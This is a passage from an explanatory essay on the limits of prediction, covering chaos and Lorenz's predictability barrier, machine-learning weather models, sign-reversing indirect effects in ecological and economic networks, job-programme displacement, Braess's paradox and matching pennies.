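The important question is what happens if observers measure ever finer detail. Suppose an error takes a time $\tau$ to spread from the second-largest size to the largest, and that each step down in size shortens this delay by a factor $r$. The total time for an error to climb from infinitely small sizes to the largest is then

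$$T = \tau(1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = \frac{\tau}{1 - r}.$$

The theory of turbulence suggests a value for $r$. In turbulent air, the difference in speed between two points a distance $l$ apart is proportional to $l^{1/3}$. An eddy of size $l$ therefore turns over in a time proportional to $l / l^{1/3} = l^{2/3}$. If errors spread as fast as eddies turn over, halving the size multiplies the delay by $r = 2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. The sum is then about $2.7\tau$.

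In Lorenz's calculation, the first delay was 6.7 days, which gives a total of 18.1 days, close to the 16.8 days he found directly. Nearly all of the total comes from the largest sizes, and all sizes below 38 metres together add about a minute and a half.

This is a much stricter limit than the exponential formula gives. Aurell and colleagues show the contrast by deriving how errors grow in turbulence once they have spread beyond the smallest eddies. If the largest eddies have size $L$ and typical speed $V$, an error reaches the tolerance $\Delta$ after a time of roughly

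$$T \sim \frac{L}{V}\left(\frac{\Delta}{V}\right)^2.$$

The formula no longer contains the starting error $\delta$, so shrinking an already tiny $\delta$ adds almost nothing to how far ahead a forecaster can predict. Accepting twice the error in the forecast lets them predict four times as far ahead.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that this fixed barrier is what Lorenz meant by the butterfly effect, rather than the ordinary sensitivity of his three equations. Palmer explains it with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose such a model is accurate for seven days. If halving the size of the boxes brings in motions whose errors grow twice as fast, the forecast gains three and a half days, and halving them again gains one and three-quarter days. Even with infinitely small boxes the total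 would be only 14 days. (He uses ½ rather than 0.63 to keep the arithmetic simple.)

### How firm is the limit?

When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the real equations of fluid motion, have such a barrier. He connects the question to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, which asks whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

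Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024), in *Revisiting Lorenz’s and Lilly’s Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, go further and deny that Lorenz's work established any firm upper bound. They give several reasons:

- Lorenz's own table doesn't show a steady factor of $2^{-2/3}$. When they recalculated the exponent for each step, it ranged from about 0.5 to 2.2 instead of staying at 0.67.
- The delays in Lorenz's table measure how long errors take to reach their full size. The time an eddy takes to turn over is physically different, and nobody has shown that the two are proportional.
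- The sum depends on how you divide up the sizes. If the list includes all the wavelengths that Lorenz's halvings skip, and each one adds its own turnover time, the total is infinite.
- The 1969 model was highly simplified, and wasn't itself chaotic.

The uneven exponents weaken the argument for a limit less than they might seem to. If every exponent is at least 0.5, each delay is at most 0.71 times the one before, and the total can't exceed about 3.4 times the first. The limit would change but still exist, as long as the pattern continues at sizes smaller than those in the table. The objection about the infinite sum isn't very persuasive either, because an error presumably doesn't need a full turnover to spread between two eddies of nearly the same size. The crudeness of the model and the lack of a physical link between the two kinds of delay are harder objections to answer.

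More realistic models give broadly similar limits. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) summarises several. It cites a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days in total, whereas the exponential formula with a five-day doubling time gives a gain of 16.6 days beyond the current range. In other simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

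In 1972 Lorenz blamed forecasters' errors mainly on patchy observations of the large weather patterns and on incomplete knowledge and rough approximation of the physics, rather than on disturbances as small as a butterfly's. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and concluded that errors in the large patterns may often be what limits regional forecasts. Forecasters can reduce these errors, so they may have room to improve before they reach the final limit, wherever it is.

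### Thirty-day forecasts, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that learned to forecast by training on decades of past weather. They asked whether there is *any* starting state from which GraphCast would forecast a month correctly. Their method worked as follows:

1. Start GraphCast from the standard reconstruction of the weather at a given moment, and run it forward.
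2. Compare the forecast with what the weather actually did.
3. Calculate how to nudge the starting state so that the forecast fits better, and make the change.
4. Repeat this many times, gradually extending the period that the forecast has to match.

They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. The improved starting states cut the average squared error at ten days by 86 percent, and the smallest reduction in any case was 77 percent. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and showed some detectable skill for 33 days.

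Vonich and Hakim found the starting states by using the weather that followed, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. A forecaster on 1 January can't adjust the starting state to fit the rest of January. The method also had nearly 11 million numbers to adjust, although the weather it had to match contained about 60 times as many. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction from all 732 cases to the ordinary starting states, the error fell by only 1 or 2 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from corrections specific to the day, which nobody knew how to find in advance.

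They interpret the result as evidence that good starting states exist, and that large weather patterns may be less sensitive to small ones than Lorenz thought. The changes may instead have made up for GraphCast's own mistakes. When they gave the same starting states to another neural network, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. If the changes had only made the starting states more accurate, Pangu-Weather would probably have improved more.

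In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim tested this directly in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the network instead, again using the weather that followed. Over ten-day forecasts from 36 starting dates, this cut GraphCast's error by 76 percent. Adjusting only the starting state cut it by 79 percent, and adjusting both cut it by 80 percent. So a forecaster can't tell from a successful correction whether the data or the model was at fault.

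They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts as well. With this restriction, the changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31 percent, down from 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 percent, up from 14. The two networks may share some of the same errors, so improving both forecasts doesn't prove that the new starting states are right. Vonich and Hakim write that they are now less certain that the 30-day results show a longer natural limit, because they can't tell where real correction stops and overfitting (tailoring the changes to one particular month) begins.

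### Why AI models don't show the butterfly effect

It is odd to use neural networks to study the butterfly effect, because they don't seem to reproduce it. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts whose starting states differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The forecasts moved apart very quickly at first in a detailed physics-based model, but not in Pangu-Weather, a neural network.

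Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the networks' training data. The data leave out small, fast motions, and the networks usually learn to forecast in steps of six to 24 hours. The networks can therefore learn the average influence of clouds and eddies on the large patterns without learning how errors in those clouds and eddies grow. On this account, the networks forecast well partly because they don't reproduce this error growth.

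Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the idea with a toy model of the atmosphere that has eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on versions of the model's data that included different amounts of detail. The network trained on the least detailed data forecast the slow variables well, but errors in its forecasts grew about eight times more slowly than in the toy model itself. Errors grew realistically fast in the network trained on the complete data, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

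Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its four versions move forward in steps of 24, six, three or one hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days, while those from the one-hour version stayed useful for only 2.0 days, and small differences between the one-hour version's forecasts grew much faster. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this faster growth is the true butterfly effect. The one-hour version also produces too much variation at the smallest sizes, and its output goes back in as input 24 times for each day forecast instead of once, so its own errors may explain part of the decline.

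In the paper, networks also learned to run the weather backwards. One made useful predictions for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Running a physics-based simulation backwards normally fails almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states. The networks apparently simulate weather that is smoother than real weather.

A model can therefore be excellent at forecasting next week's weather and still be unsuitable for working out how a small disturbance, such as one caused by an action, would change it.

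### Actions as small disturbances

An action changes the state of the world slightly, and in a chaotic system that change grows just as an error does. For example, the tarmac on the town's new road warms the air above it, and the lorries stir up the wind. If the atmosphere is as unstable as Lorenz believed, the weather some weeks or months after the road opens will be completely different from what it would have been without the road, and different storms will occur.

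Scientists disagree about how small a disturbance can be and still have this result. A letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* argues that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because the stickiness of air damps out such a tiny movement. Lorenz left the question open in 1972. He thought the influence of a flap might spread in turbulent air but not in calm air, and might never cross the equator. A road full of lorries disturbs the air much more than a butterfly does, so the damping argument is weaker in that case.

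Even if the road does change the weather, nobody can say which storms it will cause. Suppose the road disturbs the air by a thousandth of the error in forecasters' measurements. If errors double every five days, the horizon formula implies that the road's influence will become large enough to matter about 50 days after the measurement error has ruined the forecast. The gap may be much shorter if errors spread upwards from small sizes, as in Lorenz's 1969 model, but any disturbance smaller than the measurement error will still become noticeable only after the forecast has failed.

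Comparing a forecast that includes the road with one that doesn't won't solve this problem. The errors in the two forecasts can cancel out for traffic, but they no longer do so past the prediction horizon of a chaotic system, because which storms the road adds or removes depends on unmeasured details of the starting state. Lorenz (1975) made the general point that if observations can't show which of several starting states is the true one, there is no basis for saying which of the later states will follow.

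Even afterward, it is hard to tell how the road changed the weather, because no one can observe the weather that would have occurred without it. Lorenz noted that using an old forecast in its place would assume that the weather was predictable. Averaging over many towns wouldn't help either, since each road would rearrange the storms differently and these differences would tend to cancel out.

### Events and averages

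Lorenz opened his talk by saying that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can help cause a tornado, so can every other flap, and so can the activities of millions of other creatures, including people. He added that if a flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that, over the years, tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order in which weather events occur.

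The toy example works the same way. Someone who knows six digits of the starting number can't predict the value at the hundredth step. But for almost every starting number, the values average 0.5 over a long run, and each digit from 0 to 9 comes up a tenth of the time. Changing the starting number changes when each digit appears, but changing how often it appears would require a different rule.

Many actions do change the rule, or at least something lasting that affects the odds. If the road covers a field with tarmac, rainwater runs off faster, and the underpass may flood in one year out of eight instead of one out of ten. An engineer can predict this without knowing the date of a single storm. The road may therefore have two very different kinds of effect on flooding. It makes floods more common, which is predictable in principle, and it rearranges the storms, which isn't. (Whether the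 rearranged storms should count in deciding to build the road is a moral question.)

Forecasters can estimate how much the road changes the odds of a flood by simulating many possible futures with the road and many without it. Detecting a small change takes a lot of runs. An increase in the yearly chance of a flood from 10 percent to 12.5 percent would be fairly clear with 5,000 runs of each kind, but random variation would easily hide it with only 50.

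Predicting averages requires a good model, though not an exact starting state. Palmer notes that many climate models still use fixed formulas for processes too small to simulate, such as cloud formation, and that this contributes to long-term errors that are sometimes substantial. Adding random noise to Lorenz's three equations changes how long the system tends to stay in each of its two main patterns. Short-term averages can also be predicted only so far ahead. Lorenz said only that weekly average temperatures and rainfall may be predictable further ahead than the daily weather.

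Not every system is chaotic. If $\lambda$ is negative, differences shrink and the forecast gets better with time. For example, a driver who loses 20 seconds at one traffic light often makes them up at the next. The new road will take vehicles off the High Street every morning because it is quicker, and a forecaster doesn't need to know where each car was the night before to predict this. A town's traffic and shops don't necessarily have the same two-week limit as the weather, though people who keep adjusting to one another can also produce chaos, even in simple games.

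Probabilities can also be enough to act on. Disaster relief agencies used to wait until a storm or flood had struck before sending food, medicine and shelter, because single forecasts were too unreliable. According to Palmer, they now weigh the costs and benefits beforehand and choose a threshold probability. If the share of ensemble forecasts showing a disaster passes that threshold, they send the supplies before it strikes.

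## Why can interacting variables reverse the expected effect?

The new road takes cars off the High Street, and the shopkeepers want to know whether they will sell more or less. Even if the town isn't chaotic and trade settles at a steady level within a year of the opening, the council may be unable to say whether that level will be higher or lower than it would have been without the road, because the road raises sales in some ways and lowers them in others. Xu and colleagues also distinguish between two things that can make a system unpredictable, small errors that grow over time and interactions that amplify or weaken a disturbance.

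### Two paths to the same shop

Some drivers used to stop and buy something. Say that each 10 percent cut in traffic directly costs the shops 3 percent of their takings, an effect of −0.3. A quieter street also attracts people on foot. If 10 percent less traffic brings 5 percent more pedestrians, and 10 percent more pedestrians add 5 percent to takings, then the road also has an indirect effect, one that reaches the shops through an intermediate variable. Its strength is the product of the two links, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is

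$$-0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.05,$$

so the shops lose half a percent of their takings for every 10 percent of traffic that disappears. But if pedestrians respond a little more strongly to the quiet, with a link of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the total is

$$-0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = +0.05,$$

and the shops gain. The break-even point is 0.6. A council that can measure this link only to within 0.2 doesn't know whether the road will help the shops or hurt them, even if it knows the other two links exactly. If the direct path were the only one, an error of 0.2 would change the size of the loss but not turn it into a gain.

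When two paths nearly cancel out, getting the direction of the total effect wrong often matters little, because the total is tiny either way. But the total can hide larger changes for particular people, such as a newsagent who relied on passing drivers or a café owner who gains from the quiet. And when variables also feed back on one another, even a large predicted effect can have the wrong sign, as an example from ecology will show.

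### Counting the paths

The shops example has three variables and two paths. The number of paths rises very quickly as variables are added. If each of $n$ variables affects all the others, the number of paths from one given variable to another that never visit the same variable twice is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-2} \frac{(n-2)!}{(n-2-k)!},$$

where $k$ is the number of stops on the way. With five variables, there is one direct path, three paths with one stop, six with two stops and six with three, which makes 16. With ten variables there are 109,601.

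Most real networks have far fewer links than this, and long paths are often weak because multiplying several fractions gives a small number. But errors also multiply along a path. If a path has four links and the council overestimates each by 20 percent, it will overestimate the path's strength by a factor of about two ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$). A path's sign depends on whether it has an even or odd number of negative links, so overlooking one negative link gives the path the wrong sign.

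### A steady push on a system near equilibrium

There is a way to add up all the paths at once. Let $x$ be a list of how far each variable is from its usual level, and let $A$ be a table, or matrix, of the interactions. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the influence of variable $j$ on the rate at which variable $i$ changes. The entries on the diagonal are each variable's influence on itself, which is negative if the variable tends to return to its usual level. If somebody applies a steady push $b$, then near the equilibrium

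$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + b.$$

When the system has settled again, nothing is changing, so $Ax + b = 0$ and

$$x = -A^{-1}b.$$

For the High Street, let the variables be the traffic removed, the number of pedestrians and the shops' takings, in that order, and let each return to its usual level at a rate of 1. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & -1 & 0 \\ -0.3 & 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \\ -0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

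The last number is −0.05, as before. The formula is more useful when there are loops, for instance if busier shops attract more pedestrians, who make the shops busier still. An influence can then go round the loop any number of times, and the inverse matrix $A^{-1}$ includes the effect of every pass.

Many weak links can together have a much larger effect than any single link. Suppose ten variables each return to their usual level at a rate of 1, and each pushes all the others with a strength of only 0.1. A steady push of size 1 on one variable raises each of the others by 0.91, about nine times what the direct link alone would contribute. If some of the links were negative, many of these contributions would cancel out, and the direction of the net effect would depend on whether the positive or negative contributions were slightly larger.

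Koslicki and Novak (2017), in *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks*, work out when an error in a single link reverses a prediction. Write $R_{ij}$ for the predicted response of variable $i$ to a steady push on variable $j$, which is an entry of $-A^{-1}$. Suppose the influence of variable $l$ on variable $k$ is really stronger than estimated by an amount $\varepsilon$. Their result, rewritten in terms of $R$, is that the true response differs from the predicted one by

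$$\frac{\varepsilon \, R_{ik} R_{lj}}{1 - \varepsilon R_{lk}}.$$

The push on $j$ moves $l$, the misjudged link passes an extra $\varepsilon$ times that movement to $k$, and the movement in $k$ reaches $i$. The denominator accounts for feedback from $k$ to $l$. The prediction has the wrong sign if this correction is larger in magnitude than $R_{ij}$ and opposite in sign. A small error can therefore make the predicted sign wrong when $R_{ij}$ is small because large positive and negative paths nearly cancel, or when feedback magnifies the error.

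The formula $-A^{-1}b$ assumes that the equilibrium is stable, that the push is too small to tip the system into a different state, and that every influence is linear. If twice as much quiet brings less than twice as many pedestrians, for example, the formula is only an approximation.

### What happens when one fish eats another's food

Ecologists have good reason to study this problem, because they have to predict how fishing one species year after year will affect the others. They call such a sustained change a press perturbation.

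Koslicki and Novak give an example with four species, labeled here as algae, shrimp, small fish and large fish. Shrimp eat algae, small fish eat shrimp, and large fish eat both small fish and shrimp. In the example, a steady boost to the small fish slightly reduces the large fish. The large fish have more small fish to eat, but the small fish also eat shrimp that the large fish would have eaten. With the example's numbers and all feedback included, the large fish gain 3.98 units through the first path and lose 4.10 through the second, a net loss of 0.12.

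Koslicki and Novak then lower one entry in the matrix, the benefit that large fish get from shrimp, from 0.045 to 0.005. The gain becomes 0.87 and the loss 0.10, so the large fish now increase by 0.77. The reduction in the entry is small compared with the strongest links in the matrix, which have a strength of 1, but it removes most of this link. An error of only 3 percent would have been enough to reverse the result, because the response of the large fish changes sign once the entry falls below about 0.0437.

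The same change also reverses the response of the algae to a steady increase in their own supply, from −12.05 to +0.68. The negative value means that supplying more algae leaves fewer of them, because of how the extra food affects the animals higher up the food chain. The original prediction was a large fall, so large effects can reverse as well as negligible ones.

If the large fish eat only small fish, the four species form a simple chain, with a single path between any two of them. Koslicki and Novak prove that errors in the strength of the links cannot then reverse any of the responses, as long as the forecaster knows who eats whom. The forecaster can therefore be sure of an effect's direction but still be badly wrong about its size. With the numbers they use, the sizes are more sensitive to such errors in the chain than in the web with the extra link.

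### How often the direction is uncertain

In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis began using simulations to test how much uncertainty about the links affects predictions of a response's direction. In a common version of this method, ecologists assume they know which species interact, draw the strength of each interaction at random, and calculate $-A^{-1}$. They repeat this many times and count how often each response is positive. According to Koslicki and Novak, Yodzis's work is among the research showing that a prediction can depend crucially on the strengths of the interactions as well as on which species interact.

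In the High Street example, suppose the council knows the sign of each of the three links but not its strength, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The shops gain if the direct loss is smaller than the product of the two indirect links. That product averages ½ × ½, so the shops have a 25 percent chance of gaining, and the council would be right to predict a loss. If a second indirect path of the same kind exists, perhaps because cleaner air also attracts shoppers, the chance of a gain rises to about 49 percent.

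In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) examined how the problem grows with the size of the network, using both simulated networks and networks based on real ecological communities. In part of the study, they treated a matrix as the truth, added random errors to its entries, and compared the signs of the responses before and after. Useful predictions required highly accurate estimates of the interaction strengths even at around 25 pairwise interactions. A network of only eight species can have that many, since eight species can form 28 pairs.

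They also compared predictions from poor information, some using rough estimates of each interaction's strength and others using only its sign. On average, the rough estimates gave more certain predictions, even when the estimates were quite inaccurate. A forecaster who knows only the signs can compare the number of positive and negative feedback loops, but in complex networks the two numbers are often nearly equal, which leaves no basis for predicting the direction of the effect. For the council's forecast, a poor survey of how pedestrians respond to traffic would probably be more useful than a diagram showing only the sign of each interaction.

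These simulations measure how sensitive predictions are to errors in the matrix, not how often ecologists have been wrong about real lakes or fisheries. In real cases, the errors may be smaller than assumed, or the matrix may leave out a species altogether. The results also depend on the range from which the strengths are drawn. If the direct link in the High Street example is known to lie between −0.8 and −1, a single indirect path will rarely outweigh it.

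### When some links dominate

Later research suggests that large networks aren't always hard to predict. In *Network complexity improves the predictive certainty of community responses to perturbations*, Iles and Novak (2014) report that complexity makes responses more predictable in food webs where the strengths of interactions are tied to the animals' body sizes instead of varying freely. The usual view is that more species and more links lower confidence in a prediction unless the strengths are well known. In a related abstract, *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically-Constrained Food Webs*, they connect their result with a decline in the influence of indirect effects as the network becomes more complex. The number of paths is therefore a poor guide to predictability on its own, because thousands of weak paths may matter less than one strong one.

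It may also be unnecessary to measure everything equally well. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues, 2013) presents a step-by-step method for deciding which measurements to improve first. In its model food webs, precise death and predation rates mattered most for long-lived top predators that eat many kinds of prey. A council could similarly vary each link in its model to see which ones reverse the result. In the shops example, it would find that pedestrians' response to quiet matters a great deal, and spend its survey budget on measuring it.

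Much cruder information is enough to answer some questions about a whole system. *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* reports that order-of-magnitude estimates of the matrix are enough to predict, with good accuracy, whether a community returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance and whether the disturbance grows before it fades. The same estimates could easily fail to predict which species will end up more common. Similarly, a council may be able to tell that trade in the town will settle after the road opens without knowing which streets will gain.

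### Helping one jobseeker at another's expense

The High Street and fish examples are theoretical. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) measured both a direct and an indirect effect in a large experiment in France. The programme paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of work, or short of work, for at least six months. Each participant had a dedicated adviser, who was supposed to meet them every week. The agency received a quarter of its fee when a participant enrolled, and the rest only if they found a job lasting at least six months and were still employed six months later.

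The direct effect should be positive, since the advice helps participants find work. But if employers don't create enough new jobs, participants may take jobs that other people would have got. Crépon and colleagues compare the extreme case to a game of musical chairs. To find out how close the programme came to it, they randomised twice:

1. They divided 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five shares of eligible jobseekers: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent.
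2. Within each area, they randomly chose that share of the eligible jobseekers and offered them the programme. About a third of those who received an offer enrolled.

The design is unusual because it includes areas with a share of 0 percent. These areas provide a comparison group of jobseekers who had no help and weren't competing with people who did.

The main results cover 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. After eight months, those offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who weren't offered it. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than jobseekers in the untouched areas. Compared with jobseekers in the untouched areas, those with an offer were only 0.3 points more likely to have a stable job (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding), which is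 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The evidence for displacement is only suggestive. The 2.1-point loss passes only a weak test of statistical significance. It was clear among men but not among women, a difference that Crépon and colleagues hadn't expected and couldn't fully explain. They also couldn't show that displacement was worse where a larger share of eligible graduates received offers. This may be because eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young jobseekers on average, so raising the share from 25 to 75 percent increased the proportion of all young jobseekers with an offer by less than ten points. Earlier studies of other programmes had given mixed results.

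The differences between areas make displacement more believable. Where unemployment was already high and the 2008 recession had begun to take effect, jobseekers without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than those in untouched areas. Elsewhere the gap was 0.9 points. This pattern is consistent with competition for scarce jobs, because one person searching better does little to create a vacancy in a slump. The size of the indirect effect therefore depended on the state of the economy, and an estimate made in a good year could have misled anyone planning for a slump.

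### Why an ordinary trial would have missed this

An ordinary trial would have offered the programme to some jobseekers in each area at random and compared them with the rest. This comparison relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which includes the idea that helping one person doesn't change what happens to another. The outcomes of the people without help are meant to show $Y_c$, Holland's notation for what would have happened if nobody had run the programme. If the programme makes it harder for those people to find work, their outcomes will be worse than $Y_c$.

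Let $g$ be the increase in a participant's chance of a stable job, compared with an untouched area, and let $h$ be the reduction for a non-participant in a programme area. The ordinary trial measures the gap between the two groups, which is $g + h$. It therefore counts the harm to non-participants as if it were a benefit to participants. If there are $m$ non-participants for every participant, the programme's total effect on employment, per participant, is really

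$$g - mh.$$

Crépon and colleagues' estimates are $g = 0.036$, $h = 0.021$ and $m = 2.3$. From an ordinary trial, researchers would have concluded that the programme created 57 stable jobs for every 1,000 participants. With displacement included, 36 participants found stable jobs because of the programme, but 48 of the 2,300 others missed out on one, a net loss of 12 jobs. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the negative figure too seriously, because the uncertainty range includes zero, but they find no evidence of a net gain. The benefit to participants had also disappeared by 12 months, so the programme seems mostly to have changed who found a job first.

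A smaller trial would solve only part of the problem. If the programme helps ten people in a city of thousands, each of the others loses very little, so $h$ is close to zero and the trial gives nearly the right value of $g$. But $m$ is very large, so $mh$ may be as large as before. The trial would correctly show that the programme helps its participants, but it could miss just as many lost jobs as before because the losses are spread across so many people.

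Spillovers can also be beneficial. A vaccine protects some unvaccinated people by making them less likely to meet an infected neighbour. This makes the unvaccinated group healthier than it would otherwise be, so an ordinary trial understates the vaccine's total benefit. Whether a trial overstates or understates a benefit depends on whether the spillover harms or helps the untreated group, which researchers often don't know in advance.

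Evaluators of the town's road could make the same mistake. Suppose the road takes 400 vehicles a day off the High Street but sends 200 of them through a neighbouring village. Evaluators who use the village as their comparison would report a fall of 600. A more distant town would be a better comparison if the road doesn't affect it. Crépon and colleagues had to make a similar assumption, that jobseekers rarely competed across the boundaries of their 235 areas. They also had no data on displacement among people who weren't eligible for the programme. If an action affects a whole country at once, there may be no unaffected area to compare with.

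## How do other agents make effects harder to predict?

An agent is a person, organisation or AI system that chooses its actions based on what it observes, including what other agents do. In the High Street model, a 10 percent cut in traffic always brings 5 percent more pedestrians, a link that may be hard to measure but doesn't change. A real shopkeeper who loses passing trade, however, might start opening in the evenings, cut prices or move to the retail park, and will probably look first at what the shop next door is doing. To predict how the road will change the street, the council therefore has to predict how the shopkeepers will respond to one another as well as to the road.

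### Ten shops over five seasons

Suppose ten shopkeepers each decide, once a season, whether to open in the evenings. Their choices in a single season can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. Over five seasons the number of possible joint histories is

$$\left(2^{10}\right)^5 = 2^{50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}.$$

An eleventh shop would multiply this by 32, and a sixth season would multiply it by 1,024.

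If the council knew the rule each shopkeeper follows, it would only have to work out one history with the road and one without. But a complete rule covers everything a shopkeeper might have seen. By the fifth season, the street could have had any of $2^{40}$ histories, so the rule must cover about a trillion situations. Real shopkeepers surely use simpler rules, such as opening late if most of the neighbours did so last season. If the council discovered these rules, it could ignore nearly all the detail in the histories.

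Games can be much harder to work out when they have more possible sequences of moves. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, compare noughts and crosses, which has 26,830 distinct sequences of moves, with chess, which has roughly $10^{123}$. Young children soon find the best way to play noughts and crosses, while nobody knows the best way to play chess. But the number of possibilities is a poor guide to how predictable people are. It can be easy to predict what thousands of drivers will do, yet impossible to predict how two people will play matching pennies, a game in which each player only chooses heads or tails.

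### What the shopkeepers know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason why planners go wrong. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns their own circumstances. The baker knows that his oven won't last another winter, and the newsagent knows that her lease ends in March and that her brother has offered her a job in Leeds. A council survey is unlikely to pick up these facts, and the newsagent may not know what she'll do until the road opens.

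In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without needing to know why it is scarce. Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. This doesn't help someone forecast the price, which depends on how badly each user needs tin and what each could use instead.

In his Nobel lecture, "The Pretence of Knowledge" (1974), Hayek argued that economists can often predict the general pattern of events but not the details. He gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the result, you would need to know the state of each player's attention, lungs and muscles at every moment. But if you know the rules, you can tell what kinds of moves to expect and what kinds to rule out. Hayek called these forecasts pattern predictions, and he considered them scientific because they can turn out to be false. For example, if a council caps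 shop rents well below what tenants would pay, it can expect more applicants than premises, without knowing who will apply. The prediction would be wrong if there were empty shops and no applicants a year later.

The council can most realistically hope for pattern predictions, but these may leave out the detail that matters. For example, a forecast that a few shops will close is little use to a patient who depends on the town's only pharmacy if it doesn't identify which shops.

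### A new road that slows everyone down

Sometimes an outsider can predict people's reactions precisely. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every journey longer. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from home to work each morning through either junction A or junction B. Two of the four roads are wide and always take 45 minutes each. The other two are narrow, and each takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it.

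| Road | Time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Home to A | $T/100$ |
| A to work | 45 |
| Home to B | 45 |
| B to work | $T/100$ |

The routes are equally good, so the drivers split evenly. With 2,000 on each, every trip takes $20 + 45 = 65$ minutes. This split is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver can save time by being the only one to switch.

Now the council builds a link from A to B so short that driving it takes no time. A forecaster who ignored the other drivers' reactions would predict a saving of 25 minutes, because at the old traffic levels a driver could take both narrow roads and reach work in $20 + 0 + 20 = 40$ minutes.

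But every driver can make the same calculation. The narrow road from home to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it always beats the 45-minute road to B. (Anyone who wants to be at B can now get there through A.) For the same reason, a driver at A should always cross to B and take the other narrow road. Everyone therefore takes both narrow roads, and every trip takes

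$$40 + 0 + 40 = 80 \text{ minutes}.$$

The trip would take 85 minutes on an old route, so nobody switches back. The drivers would all be better off if they agreed to ignore the link, but any one of them could then save 25 minutes by breaking the agreement.

4,000 drivers can choose among three routes in $3^{4000}$ ways, but the council only has to consider one of them, because the narrow roads are the better choice whatever anyone else does. The council needs to know how many drivers there are, how long each road takes and that drivers prefer shorter trips, but nothing about their jobs, habits or plans.

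The harm is still easy to miss, since it depends on the amount of traffic. With $N$ drivers, where $N$ is no more than 4,500, a trip takes $N/200 + 45$ minutes without the link and $N/50$ minutes with it. The link therefore shortens trips when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers and lengthens them when there are more. A town with 2,000 drivers would cut its trips from 55 minutes to 40 by building the link, and might then recommend it in good faith to a larger town, where it could make trips longer.

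### Two pennies

Each driver in Braess's example has a best choice whatever the others do. Prediction is much harder when two agents want opposite things and each one's best choice depends on guessing the other's. In 2001, Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that perfectly rational players in such a game may never learn to predict each other.

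One example is matching pennies, in which two players, A and B, each turn a penny to Heads or Tails at the same moment. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they don't. If the loser always pays the winner a dollar, and money is all they care about, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with a 50 percent chance of Heads. A then can't predict which side B will choose, but can correctly predict the probabilities.

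Foster and Young replace the dollar with snacks:

- If both play Heads, B buys A an ice cream cone.
- If both play Tails, B buys A a milkshake.
- If A plays Heads and B plays Tails, A buys B a coke.
- If A plays Tails and B plays Heads, A buys B a bag of chips.

They play once a day, their tastes never change, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack. Suppose for now that each cares only about today's result.

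Say that B values the chips at 2 and the coke at 3, and that having to buy a cone is worth −2 to her and a milkshake −4. If she thinks A will play Heads with probability $p$, then Heads is worth $-2p + 2(1-p)$ to her and Tails is worth $3p - 4(1-p)$. The two are equal when

$$2 - 4p = 7p - 4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{6}{11}.$$

If $p$ is less than 6/11, she should play Heads, and if it is more, she should play Tails. She has a reason to choose at random only if her forecast is exactly 6/11.

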